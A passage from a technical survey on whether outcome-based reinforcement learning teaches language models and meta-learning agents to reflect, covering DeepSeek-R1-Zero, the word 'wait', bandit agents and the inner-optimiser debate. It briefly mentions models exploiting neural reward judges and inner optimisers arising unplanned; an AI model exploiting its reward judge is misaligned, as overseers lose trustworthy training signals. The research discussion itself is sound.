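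Extra support for self-analysis can still determine whether a particular agent learns anything. SCoRe's starting model revised so badly that outcome reward was likely to eliminate revision before the model could improve at it. A bonus for successful revision, or a rule that keeps revision going for a while, can give an agent time to improve. An agent whose early checks do more good than harm doesn't face the same obstacle.

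The strict claim holds when the examination has no effect on any rewarded result. This is true of the final verdict in RefGRPO, and of an analysis that could help only with the next problem. In these cases the effects of outcome reward on the examination cancel out on average, so more attempts won't help. Instead of adding a reward for self-analysis, a designer could make the examination affect a rewarded result, for example by letting the agent try again after it flags an error, or by basing the reward on a series of problems.

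## Where language models get their habit of reflection

Rewarding only results can reinforce useful checks once an agent makes them. To find out whether it also gave language models the habit of checking their work, researchers compare a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. The result depends partly on whether they count reflective words or reflective behaviour.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

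The belief that reflection emerges from reward alone comes mainly from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek made this model by training DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, on questions in mathematics, programming and logic. It used fixed rules to score accuracy, comparing each final answer with a key or running the model's code on test cases. It also scored format by checking that the reasoning was between the right tags, and gave the two scores equal weight. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company chose not to have another neural network judge the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

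At each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps. On AIME 2024, the share of correct responses rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy improved most on the hardest level, from about 55 to 90 per cent.

The responses also became much longer, and the model began to interrupt itself. In the best-known example, it was partway through solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation. The published excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer, so it doesn't show whether starting over worked.

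DeepSeek also counted reflective words. Three people chose ten, including "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "verify" and "check". The combined count of these words rose 5- to 7-fold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

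At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The surge in "wait" came close to this change, so the higher limit may also have caused part of it.

The 5- to 7-fold rise in the overall count of reflective words is also less impressive given how much longer the responses became. When Liu and colleagues compared the base model with R1-Zero on MATH questions, the average correct response had grown from 621 to 4,965 characters and the average incorrect one from 1,039 to 8,206, both about eightfold. If DeepSeek's figure is a count per response, reflective words became no more common relative to the rest of the text. The added length can't explain why "wait" went from almost no use to frequent use, but it could explain the rise in the overall count.

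GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers probably explains some of the extra length. It can't easily explain all of it, because the same bias favours short right answers, yet right answers grew just as much. Writing at length may have spread from wrong answers to right ones, or the extra steps may have helped the model reach right answers.

### What the base models already did

Liu and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V3-Base reflected before any reinforcement learning by running it on 500 MATH questions. They cross-checked a keyword search against the judgement of another language model because both methods produce errors. A search for "check again", for example, picks up a solution that only tries one number after another. They left "wait" off the keyword list because it produced too many false positives.

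The base model already reflected fairly often, though less often than R1-Zero. In a response about Pascal's triangle it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." A reward for correct answers would hardly teach a model to write "awkward silence". The phrase looks like it came from an online forum, which suggests that the rest of the sentence did too.

Models also differ in the words they use when reflecting. The Qwen2.5 models often wrote "re-evaluate", "re-examine" and "verify again", which never appeared in the DeepSeek models' responses, while Llama models tended to write "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect that these differences come from the pretraining data. In an earlier blog post, *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues found signs of reflection in every family of base models they tried except Llama-3.

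DeepSeek has since conceded much of this. The supplement to the 2025 *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* says that the company trained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text written by other models. But some of those pages contained many answers by OpenAI's models, and the mathematics and code in the training data exposed the base model to a large amount of written-out reasoning. The supplement adds that this exposure helps the base model produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning can then pick out and improve the good ones. This is very close to the view that training selects among abilities the model already has.

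R1-Zero's base model already reflected before reinforcement learning, which made the reflection more frequent and may have made it more useful. R1-Zero therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning can produce reflection in a model that lacks it.

### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

If a base model has to reflect a little before reward can make it reflect a lot, a base model that hardly reflects should gain less from the same training. The Countdown experiments of Gandhi and colleagues, in which Qwen-2.5-3B ended with about twice the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B, support this. Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, they would look like this:

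- *Verification* compares a result with what the problem requires, such as noticing that 30 + 4 is 34.
- *Backtracking* abandons a failing approach, such as giving up on sums and trying multiplication.
- *Subgoal setting* chooses an intermediate step, such as making an 8.
- *Backward chaining* works back from the target, such as noticing that 32 is 8 × 4.

Before training, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama. Around step 30 of 250, Qwen's responses became longer and more accurate, and it verified and backtracked more often. Llama did little of either throughout training. The larger Llama-3.1-70B still seldom backtracked, so a bigger model didn't automatically have the missing habits.

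Claude-3.5-Sonnet wrote the Countdown solutions that let Llama catch up. They showed backtracking alone, backtracking with one other habit, or all four habits. Solutions with wrong answers helped as much as those with right ones, so the examples must have taught Llama how to search for solutions rather than the solutions themselves.

In the model trained on examples of all four habits, reward then made verification and backtracking more frequent, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. But each of the declining habits survived when the examples had paired it only with backtracking. So whether a habit survived depended on the model's other habits, not just on its own usefulness. A habit can also disappear before reward has a chance to strengthen it. After training on examples with empty reasoning, Qwen stopped exploring the behaviours it had previously shown.

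These examples came from another language model and dealt with the same puzzle as the test, so a further experiment provides better evidence about pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found that verification and backtracking were rare even there. They selected one set of documents rich in the four habits and another with almost none. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, then continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other, each containing 8.3 million tokens.

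Under the same reinforcement learning, the Llama trained on the first set matched Qwen, while the one trained on the other set improved only a little. The habits are the most likely cause of the difference, since the amount of text, the format and the rewriting model were the same. But documents in which people check their work may also differ in other ways, such as containing harder problems.

Pretraining also supplies knowledge, which is easy to confuse with good habits. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with reinforcement learning, its average score on five benchmarks rose only from 3.3 to 6.8 per cent. When they first continued its pretraining on mathematical web text, reinforcement learning raised the score from 6.0 to 14.8 per cent. Nobody had chosen this text for examples of reflection, so some of Llama's weakness was probably weakness at mathematics. Countdown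 needs little more than arithmetic, so Gandhi and colleagues' result is easier to attribute to habits, but also harder to extend to other subjects.

### The history of one word

None of these experiments shows where a particular reflective phrase comes from. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through 120 models and training checkpoints. They built on earlier findings of reflection before reinforcement learning, including *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-training* (Essential AI, 2025). They counted how often each model wrote "wait" per 1,000 tokens while solving MATH problems, and treated any rate below 0.05, or one "wait" in 20,000 tokens, as near absence.

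| Training | Models that wrote "wait" afterwards | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that already wrote it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already wrote it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

Reasoning traces are long worked solutions, often by another model, that keep the false starts and second thoughts. Nearly all models trained on them started using the word "wait". The one exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, hardly used it and tended to begin sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, so the words a model uses to reflect seem to depend on which traces it was trained on.

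A model can evidently do well on these problems without writing "wait". The 18 zero-RL runs raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of them the word remained almost absent. One of these 17 models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent but wrote it only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Part of that gain came from overcoming a prompt that suited the base model badly. Still, it finished slightly above a model trained from the same base on DeepSeek-R1's traces, which scored 89.5 per cent and wrote "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens.

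The clearest history belongs to OLMo-3, a model with seven billion parameters whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of its training. Kou and colleagues measured it as follows:

| Stage | Accuracy on MATH problems | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| Mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| After zero-RL | 84.9% | 12.68 |

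Mid-training is a late part of pretraining that uses selected material, which in this case included reasoning traces. The word became about a hundred times more common during this stage, before the model had received any reward. Zero-RL later multiplied its frequency by about two and a half.

The last figure depends heavily on how the model's answers are sampled. At a lower temperature, which makes the model choose likely words more consistently, the trained model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5.1 for its base model. About 29 per cent of the trained model's responses reached the length limit. Many of the extra "waits" may therefore come from the model repeating itself in a loop rather than reconsidering its answer.

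Reinforcement learning does not always make the word more common. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no KL penalty, and the word's rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value. The developers' training had raised it to 1.58 times that value after the same number of steps. The base model already used the word in both cases, but the details of the training determined whether it became more frequent.

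In another experiment, the researchers deliberately taught a small Qwen model to write "wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait," after which it wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, its accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent, and it did not write the word once in about three million tokens. The word almost disappeared under a more generous length limit too, so a tight limit, which might have penalised such wordy answers, is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

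This seems to contradict Gandhi and colleagues, who found that the habits they planted grew. A plausible explanation is that they planted useful behaviour, while Kou and colleagues planted a way of opening sentences. Rewarding outcomes reinforces backtracking that finds answers, but not a word that has no effect on the answer. If so, the two results fit the earlier calculation that reward favours only checks that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The experiments also differ in their models, tasks and algorithms, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

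### The exception

General-Reasoner, a zero-RL model built on Qwen3-4B-Base, did start writing "wait". Kou and colleagues found the word once in 434,190 tokens from the base model and 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens after training, an increase of more than a hundredfold. Other samples gave rates between 0.14 and 0.37 per 1,000 tokens, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Most uses began a self-correction, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here."

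Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was already latent in the base model. Qwen's developers had increased the share of reasoning and synthetic data late in pretraining, though it is unclear whether that data included reasoning traces. The same training on Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model from the same family, left the rate at 0.04, just below the threshold.

Calling a behaviour "latent" can be too convenient an explanation, because the label fits any behaviour that later appears. It has some content here because the word "wait" occurred once before training. If the base model's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, that is about one answer in 430, which is often enough for training to reinforce a useful habit. But a single occurrence is weak evidence about the true rate, and training removed the word from other base models in which it was equally rare. Its presence before training therefore explains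 how "wait" could have spread in this model, but not why it spread in this one and not the others.

### A word is not the behaviour

Kou and colleagues stress that they measured the use of a word, and that a model can reflect without it. For example, the Countdown model of Lee and colleagues marks its failed attempts with "(not 28)", which a search for "wait" would miss. Kou and colleagues also looked for openings such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check", and found that these did not replace "wait" in the zero-RL models. This wider search would still miss markers like "(not 28)".

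Zeng and colleagues reported that verification and backtracking rose from almost none of Mistral-Small-24B's responses to about half during zero-RL. Kou and colleagues measured the model that came out of that project and found that accuracy rose from 21.4 to 75.8 per cent while "wait" remained below 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. If both findings are right, reinforcement learning made checking common in the model without teaching it the usual vocabulary for checking. This would be the best evidence so far that reward can build a habit of reflection from very little, and tracing the history of the word "wait" would not reveal it.

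The first finding is open to doubt because Zeng and colleagues relied on a language model to recognise the behaviour. Kou and colleagues tested two such judges on 60 sentences that OLMo-3 had written before and after zero-RL. Human experts' labels, adjusted for how the sentences had been chosen, put the share that revised something at 1.3 per cent before training and 15.9 per cent after. One judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent, because it wrongly labelled many of the base model's sentences as revisions. The other judge's results were close to the experts'.

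A bad judge can therefore miss an increase in reflection, and another might report one that didn't happen. Gandhi and colleagues' counts also depend on a language model, but their main result doesn't, because it compares accuracy after different kinds of preparation. For Mistral-Small, the obvious next step is to have people read a sample of its answers. The experts' labels for OLMo-3 are firmer evidence, and they suggest that training increased real revision and not just the number of "waits". But 60 sentences is a small sample, and OLMo-3 had already been trained on reasoning traces.

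### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or amplify them?

The strongest claim that reinforcement learning adds abilities comes from a much larger model. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to a trillion-parameter base model and report that it spontaneously developed self-verification, clearly structured answers and a habit of pursuing several lines of reasoning in parallel. It learned from fewer samples than a 104-billion-parameter model and reached a higher level. Kou and colleagues' zero-RL comparison included no model above 32 billion parameters, so their findings can't rule out new abilities in larger models.

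Tang and colleagues propose that both sides of the dispute are right about different periods of training. In an early "discovery" phase, training widens the range of problems a model can solve. In a longer "sharpening" phase, the model becomes more reliable within that range. But their "discovery" is closer to amplification than the name suggests. They describe it as unlocking dormant pathways, and say that the base model rarely reasons step by step because the necessary tokens have very low probabilities. Their training method aims to raise those probabilities aggressively.

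The method also pushes the model towards reflection in indirect ways. Its first stage adds up the training signal over all tokens without dividing by length, so long correct answers count for more. Next, the model produces several solutions to each question, and the researchers select the shortest correct one. The model then removes the parts of that solution it judges redundant, and the researchers fine-tune the original base model on the result before more reinforcement learning. The process still meets the narrow definition of "spontaneous", because no human wrote these examples and no reward went to checking, but it involves more than rewarding right answers.

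DeepSeek tried to rule out copied reasoning by using an older base model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes zero-RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. The trained model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and 18.1 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 per cent for the ordinary fine-tuned version. DeepSeek takes this as further evidence that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies by itself.

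The date makes it unlikely that the base model had seen traces from models like o1, which is an advantage over later experiments. But the model may still have seen human mathematicians reconsidering their own work. The results also include accuracy but no count of reflection, and in Kou and colleagues' runs accuracy rose considerably while at least the familiar words of reflection stayed absent. So the experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning improves reasoning without copied traces, but much weaker evidence about reflection.

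Longer training might still produce a habit of reflection that an experiment of a few hundred steps could easily miss. Gandhi and colleagues trained for 250 steps and Kou and colleagues' own runs on OLMo-3 lasted 400, whereas R1-Zero used "wait" only occasionally before step 7,000. By the earlier estimate, a check that appears in one attempt in 10,000 needs between 930,000 and four million attempts to stand out from chance, depending on how much it helps. R1-Zero passed 930,000 attempts around step 1,800 and four million around step 7,800.

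But this is still amplification, because the check has to appear occasionally before training can reinforce it. Long training could add something new if, as described earlier, improving one skill makes another worth using.

The available results give this possibility only limited support. Wu and colleagues examined eight trained models and found that each had lost more solvable questions than it gained. After DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B by zero-RL for more than 10,000 steps, the model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024, while a copy of the same base model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 72.6 per cent. In this case, the base model gained more from imitating a stronger model's reasoning than from a long search for its own. According to Tang and colleagues, too, discovery comes early, and most later training only sharpens what the model can already do.

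A base model's prior training matters as well as its size. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed because the models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Qwen2-Math-7B, which is the same size as the smaller of these, succeeded, probably because its developers had trained it specifically for mathematics. DeepSeek recommends large models for this kind of research, but its results suggest that a small model can also succeed if it has had the right training beforehand.

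### Does copied reflection count as spontaneous?

Learning to predict text meets the narrow definition of rewarding only results, which excludes only a reward for self-analysis, because the model isn't rewarded for checking its work. But prediction can teach reflection more directly than an outcome reward does. Whenever a writer in the training text catches a mistake and writes "wait", training raises the probability of "wait" at exactly that point. An outcome reward gives only a final score, which doesn't identify which of several thousand words deserved the credit.

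To predict a word like "wait" well, a model also needs some sign that the previous step was wrong. Pretraining may therefore give a base model a rough ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and OLMo-3's base model did write "wait" more often after a planted error than after correct steps. Reinforcement learning could then improve this ability and make the model use it more often.

It matters, though, whether a model learned to reflect from ordinary human writing or from reasoning traces. People who correct a calculation on a forum don't intend it as a lesson for machines. Developers collect reasoning traces because they show the sort of thinking a model should learn, and the traces often come from models already trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, for example, trained its smaller models on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1. A model that learns to write "wait" from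 such traces is copying a habit that reward had probably strengthened in the model that produced them.

Reinforcement learning may still have contributed to the habit one generation earlier, even though 13 of 14 models picked up "wait" from traces. People wrote down some second thoughts, early models learned to imitate them, reward made the imitation more frequent, and later models copied the result. This sequence fits the evidence, although nobody has followed it from beginning to end. Even R1-Zero may not be the first model in it, because its base model's training data included OpenAI answers.

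The sequence also makes clean experiments harder to run. Kou and colleagues found that all four of the newer Qwen3.5 base models they measured already write "wait" about once or twice per 1,000 tokens. Zero-RL on a base like these can show how reward changes an existing habit of reflection, but not whether reward could have produced one. To test that, researchers need an agent that has never been trained on text in which people reconsider their thinking.

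## Networks that had no human reasoning to copy

Small networks trained from random weights on games and puzzles have no human reasoning to copy. They never read text, so they can't have picked up a habit from a web forum or a reasoning trace. They also can't write "wait", so any evidence that they reconsider has to come from their choices or from the numbers inside them.

### Learning while the weights stay fixed

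The most useful of these networks are recurrent, meaning they carry some of their internal activity from one step to the next. This activity, called the hidden state, works as a memory. Training changes the weights slowly, over thousands of episodes, while the hidden state changes at every step.

In 2016, two groups used this difference to build agents that learn new tasks with their weights fixed. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, followed much the same procedure:

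1. Pick a task at random from a family of related tasks and clear the hidden state.
2. Let the agent act for a fixed time. At each step, give it its last action and the reward that action earned.
3. Adjust the weights to raise the total reward over the whole time spent on the task.
4. Repeat with other tasks, then freeze the weights and test the agent on new ones.

The agent can't do well by storing one task's answer in its weights, because the next task has a different answer. It does better if its hidden state records what has worked so far and its weights use that record to make good choices. The trained network has then learned a procedure for learning, although it was never directly rewarded for learning.

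In the version by Duan and colleagues, the agent attempts the same task several times and keeps its hidden state between attempts. One task is a maze whose layout and target stay the same for several attempts. A careful search on the first attempt can be worthwhile because it helps on the second, and the total reward covers both. According to a survey, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this objective makes rapid exploration necessary without stating it as a goal. The objective also solves the problem in Byrnes's example of the young bird, whose practice went unrewarded because its benefit came later.

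### One episode with a two-armed bandit

A bandit is an imaginary gambling machine with several arms, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. In one two-armed version Wang and colleagues used, one arm pays 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. The better arm is picked again for each episode of 100 pulls.

An ideal learner would start with both possibilities equally likely. A win on the left is three times as likely if left is the better arm, so it triples the odds in favour of left. A loss on the left divides them by three. An episode might begin like this:

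| Pull | Result | Probability that left is the better arm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first | | 50% |
| 1. Left | Win | 75% |
| 2. Left | Win | 90% |
| 3. Left | Loss | 75% |
| 4. Left | Loss | 50% |
| 5. Left | Loss | 25% |
| 6. Right | Win | 10% |

The learner switches after the fifth pull because the evidence now favours the right arm. It needs to remember only one number, which goes up by one after a win on the left or a loss on the right, and down by one after a loss on the left or a win on the right. A recurrent network could keep something like this number in its hidden state without ever calculating a probability.

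Wang and colleagues confirmed that their agent depended on seeing its rewards. When they removed the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance, although they still used the same rewards to train the weights. With the input restored, the trained agent played new bandits well even though its weights were frozen. When the two arms had unrelated chances of giving a reward, it did better than UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard methods designed by people, but worse than the Gittins index, an optimal rule for such problems.

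The learned procedure suits the tasks that produced it. Agents trained on bandit tasks with linked arms, where a good left arm meant a bad right one, did worse when the arms were unrelated. They had learned to save time by treating evidence about one arm as evidence about the other, and this misled them on the new tasks.

Duan and colleagues found a different limitation. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, their agent earned an average of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for the best approximation of the Gittins index they tried. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the agent earned 438.9 and the approximation earned 463.7. They then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins choices, and it matched them. So the network could represent the better procedure, but training by reward hadn't produced it.

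### Paying for information and adjusting the speed of learning

In the two-armed bandit with linked arms, both arms are equally informative, so an agent can do well by always pulling the one that looks better. Wang and colleagues therefore built a bandit with eleven arms in which the agent has to give up some reward to learn. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals which arm pays 5. For example, a payment of 0.2 means that the second arm pays 5.

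The first pull earns 1.4 on average if the agent tries an ordinary arm, but only 0.55 if it pulls the eleventh. Over the five pulls in an episode, however, pulling the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times earns an average of 20.55, while trying the ordinary arms one by one until the best turns up earns an average of 11. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then used what it had learned. An agent rewarded for one pull at a time would have had no reason to pull the eleventh arm.

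In another experiment the better arm changed during the episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. A simple learner keeps an estimate of how well an arm pays and corrects it after each pull:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

If the estimate is 0.5 and the arm gives a reward of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.55 and a learning rate of 0.5 moves it to 0.75. A high rate is better when the arms change quickly, because old results soon stop being relevant. Nobody told the agent which kind of episode it was in, but when Wang and colleagues fitted this rule to its choices, they found higher learning rates in the episodes that changed quickly. The agent was adjusting how it learned as well as what it believed, although a fit to its behaviour doesn't show that the network contains a learning rate.

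### Two tasks from psychology

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish an animal that repeats whatever action was rewarded from one that plans with a model of the world. In the version by Wang and colleagues, the agent chooses between two actions. One leads to room A 75 per cent of the time and to room B 25 per cent of the time, and the other has the opposite probabilities. One room usually contains a reward and the other seldom does, and the agent has to find out which.

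Suppose the agent takes the first action, ends up in room B by chance and finds a reward. An agent following a simple habit would repeat that action. An agent that knew how the rooms were connected would switch to the second action, which is more likely to lead back to room B. The trained network switched, although its training algorithm used no model of the world.

Wang and colleagues caution that other explanations fit the same pattern. For example, the connections between actions and rooms stayed the same in every episode, so the network could have learned a fixed rule such as "after a reward in room B, take the second action" and followed it without looking ahead. The experiment shows that the trained agent learned differently from the algorithm that trained it, but it doesn't establish that the agent planned.

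The other task comes from the psychologist Harry Harlow, who in 1949 offered monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always had food under it. After several trials he replaced both objects. Experienced monkeys guessed on the first trial with each new pair and then chose correctly every time. Wang and colleagues replaced the objects with photographs on a simulated screen, and agents chose one by turning to face it. The best agents also guessed once and then chose correctly, even with photographs that had never appeared in training.

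With the better of two network designs and the best settings, 43 per cent of training runs reached the highest possible score. With the other design, 26 per cent did. Within each group, the runs differed only in their random starting points. This fits the view that reward strengthens what is already there. Even an untrained recurrent network responds somewhat differently after a reward than after a penalty, which gives training something to strengthen, but some starting points seem to offer more than others.

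### A second learning algorithm or just a good policy?

These results became the subject of a dispute over whether trained networks develop their own learning algorithms. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that the brain does too. On their account, dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex's connections, and the region's activity then becomes a second, more efficient learning algorithm. They list conditions that are together sufficient for this.

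Matt Botvinick, a co-author who led neuroscience research at DeepMind, said in an interview that the second algorithm had appeared out of thin air. In his account, this happens when a system has memory, a reward-based algorithm trains its weights, and its tasks are related. If those conditions are enough, inner learning should be common, and people who build such systems may get it without intending to. In 2020, some AI safety researchers took this as evidence that inner optimisers, networks that run their own search, would also be common.

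Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the result followed from elementary theory. An agent that doesn't know which arm is better has to look at the rewards from each, so any good policy must depend on the history of pulls and rewards, just as a program that plays the video game Pong has to look at the ball. Researchers happen to call a good bandit policy a "learning algorithm", so a network that plays bandits well seems to have developed one. Shah accepted that both descriptions were reasonable, but denied that the experiments provided any evidence about whether a network contains a search.

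Shah is right about what a good solution has to do, and the experiments don't show whether an agent is searching or following a simple rule. An agent could pass Harlow's test by choosing the same picture again if it was rewarded and switching to the other if it wasn't. But elementary theory doesn't guarantee that training will find a good solution. More than half of the runs on Harlow's task fell short of the highest score, and the agent trained by Duan and colleagues didn't find the best policy for bandit problems with 50 arms. How often training succeeds is an empirical question that these papers help to answer.

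Botvinick's "thin air" also needs some qualification. The 2016 paper by Wang and colleagues deliberately extends earlier work in which recurrent networks learned new prediction tasks with fixed weights. The researchers chose the family of tasks, fed the rewards back into the network and expected it to solve Harlow's task as the monkeys had. Nobody wrote the network's learning rule, but the researchers designed the conditions for it to learn one.

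Abram Demski, who also took part in the discussion, distinguished inner search from inner control. A searching system generates several options, evaluates them and picks the best, while a controller steers towards a result without comparing options, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room. By this distinction, the agent in Harlow's task could be just a controller, even though it learns.

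Demski also argued that there is no sharp boundary between learning and ordinary prediction. A program might forecast the weather in a place where rain tends to persist. After one rainy day it makes a better forecast for the next, which looks like learning from a single example but may be a fixed rule. If the patterns themselves keep changing, so that rain comes in long spells one month and on alternate days the next, a good forecaster has to adapt in more and more ways. At some point a general method of learning becomes simpler than a separate rule for every pattern. The bandit agents are closer to simple prediction than to general learning, since a few running totals would account for most of what they do.

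### Why not knowing the task makes exploration worthwhile

Both descriptions, a second learning algorithm and a policy that depends on history, rest on the same theory. An agent that doesn't know which task it faces can treat its own uncertainty as part of its situation. In Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, the agent's state includes a belief, which is a probability for each possible task. Each observation changes the belief by Bayes's rule, as in the table of pulls. The value of an action then has two parts:

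value of an action = expected reward now + expected value of the best later choices, given what the action reveals

In the eleven-armed bandit, the first part favours an ordinary arm, but the second part favours the arm that reveals the answer, and by a much larger margin. The best policy therefore gathers information without a separate reward for curiosity. It stops when nothing left to learn would change its choices enough to make up for the reward it loses by exploring.

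Exact calculation is impossible for all but the simplest families of tasks, because the number of possible histories grows too quickly. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why training can still approximate the answer. Suppose training includes 1,000 episodes in which the agent pulled left twice and won both times. Left is the better arm in about 900 of them, the proportion given by Bayes's rule. Learning what works best after each history therefore builds the right probabilities into the agent during training.

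Ortega and colleagues also looked inside a small recurrent network to see what its memory held. They trained it to predict tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias was equally likely. An ideal predictor needs only the number of heads and tails so far:

probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

After two heads and a tail, the answer is 3/5, whatever order they came in. If the network had found this solution, heads followed by tails should leave it in much the same state as tails followed by heads. When Ortega and colleagues plotted the hidden states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid that closely resembled the ideal one. This is better evidence about the inside of a network than its choices alone. However, it comes from a prediction task rather than from reward, and it shows the network keeping a tally, with no sign of a search.

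Ortega and colleagues also argue that such learning could arise even if nobody divided experience into tasks. A network with limited memory that receives an endless stream of observations must keep returning to some of its earlier states. Each return works like the start of a new episode, because the memory is the same while the world may have changed. Continued training therefore works like training on a family of tasks. They warn that designers could not easily control what the network learned this way. The argument is mathematical and concerns idealised systems, but it supports Botvinick's suggestion that inner learning can arise without being planned.

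### Applying the theory to reflection in language models

A language model facing a new question is like the bandit agent in that it doesn't know which of several answers is right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this comparison in *Beyond Markovian* to explain when reflection should appear. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee it. If a model can memorise the answers to its training questions, the best policy is to state them at once, for much the same reason that a perfect agent would never stop to think.

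One experiment limited a model's responses to 32 tokens during GRPO training. The model learned to give the final answer without writing out its reasoning. Over several passes through the training questions, its accuracy on them rose to match that of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did much worse on new questions. A reward for right answers therefore favours reasoning only when the model can't get the answers with less computation.

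Zhang and colleagues use a branching tree with four equally likely answers to illustrate the benefit of adapting. A policy that can't respond to feedback has to settle on one answer and succeeds a quarter of the time, while one that detects a failure can go back and try another answer until it succeeds. With ten successive two-way branches there are 1,024 possible answers, and the first policy succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. The second always succeeds eventually, but it may have to try all 1,024.

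The illustration assumes that the agent finds out whether each attempt has failed. A bandit produces a reward or doesn't after each attempt, but a language model working on a new question gets no reward until it has finished, and perhaps not even then. It has to judge from its own text whether an attempt went wrong. The theory therefore explains why an agent that can tell failed attempts from successful ones should use that ability to switch approaches, but not how it acquires the ability.

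The contrast with ordinary reinforcement learning is also less sharp than the paper suggests. Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues used ordinary training algorithms, and their agents still learned to gather information and adapt. The agents could do this because they had a large family of tasks to train on, a memory, and a reward that covered enough time for the information to become useful. A language model meets similar conditions if it trains on more questions than it can memorise and can read back what it has written.

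Zhang and colleagues' training method, BARL, builds the uncertainty into the training signal. The model first writes five solutions to a question, and their final answers become rival hypotheses alongside the correct one. After every 128 tokens, the method measures how far the new text has raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer. It also works out how far each rival would have predicted that change, and gives each hypothesis a weight:

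weight = model's current probability for that answer × exp(−β × total mismatch so far)

When β is 1, a hypothesis whose predictions are off by 0.5 on each of three steps keeps about 22 per cent of its weight. Training then favours text that makes progress under the hypotheses that still have weight, which makes the model more likely to drop an approach that has stopped fitting the evidence.

The clearest demonstration is a small network trained from scratch. It is given a 0, 1 or 2 and has to produce that symbol three times in a row within 29 steps, just enough to try all 27 possible triplets. During training it is given only 0s and 1s. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to produce 000 and 111, and it failed when given a 2 in testing. When trained with BARL, the network learned to try one triplet after another and usually passed.

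But BARL gave the network credit for every plausible triplet it had not yet tried, including 222, the answer to the test, which ordinary training never rewarded. Memorising was also easier with only two training tasks than it would be with many. The comparison shows that rewarding the elimination of hypotheses can teach a network to explore, but it gives little evidence about whether rewarding results could do the same with more varied training.

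On mathematics, Zhang and colleagues compared BARL with GRPO and with a method that rewards progress towards the correct answer but ignores the rival hypotheses. These are the average accuracies on four benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Progress reward | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6% | 58.4% | 59.6% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.4% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 65.1% |
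| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5% | 58.9% | 58.7% | 59.3% |

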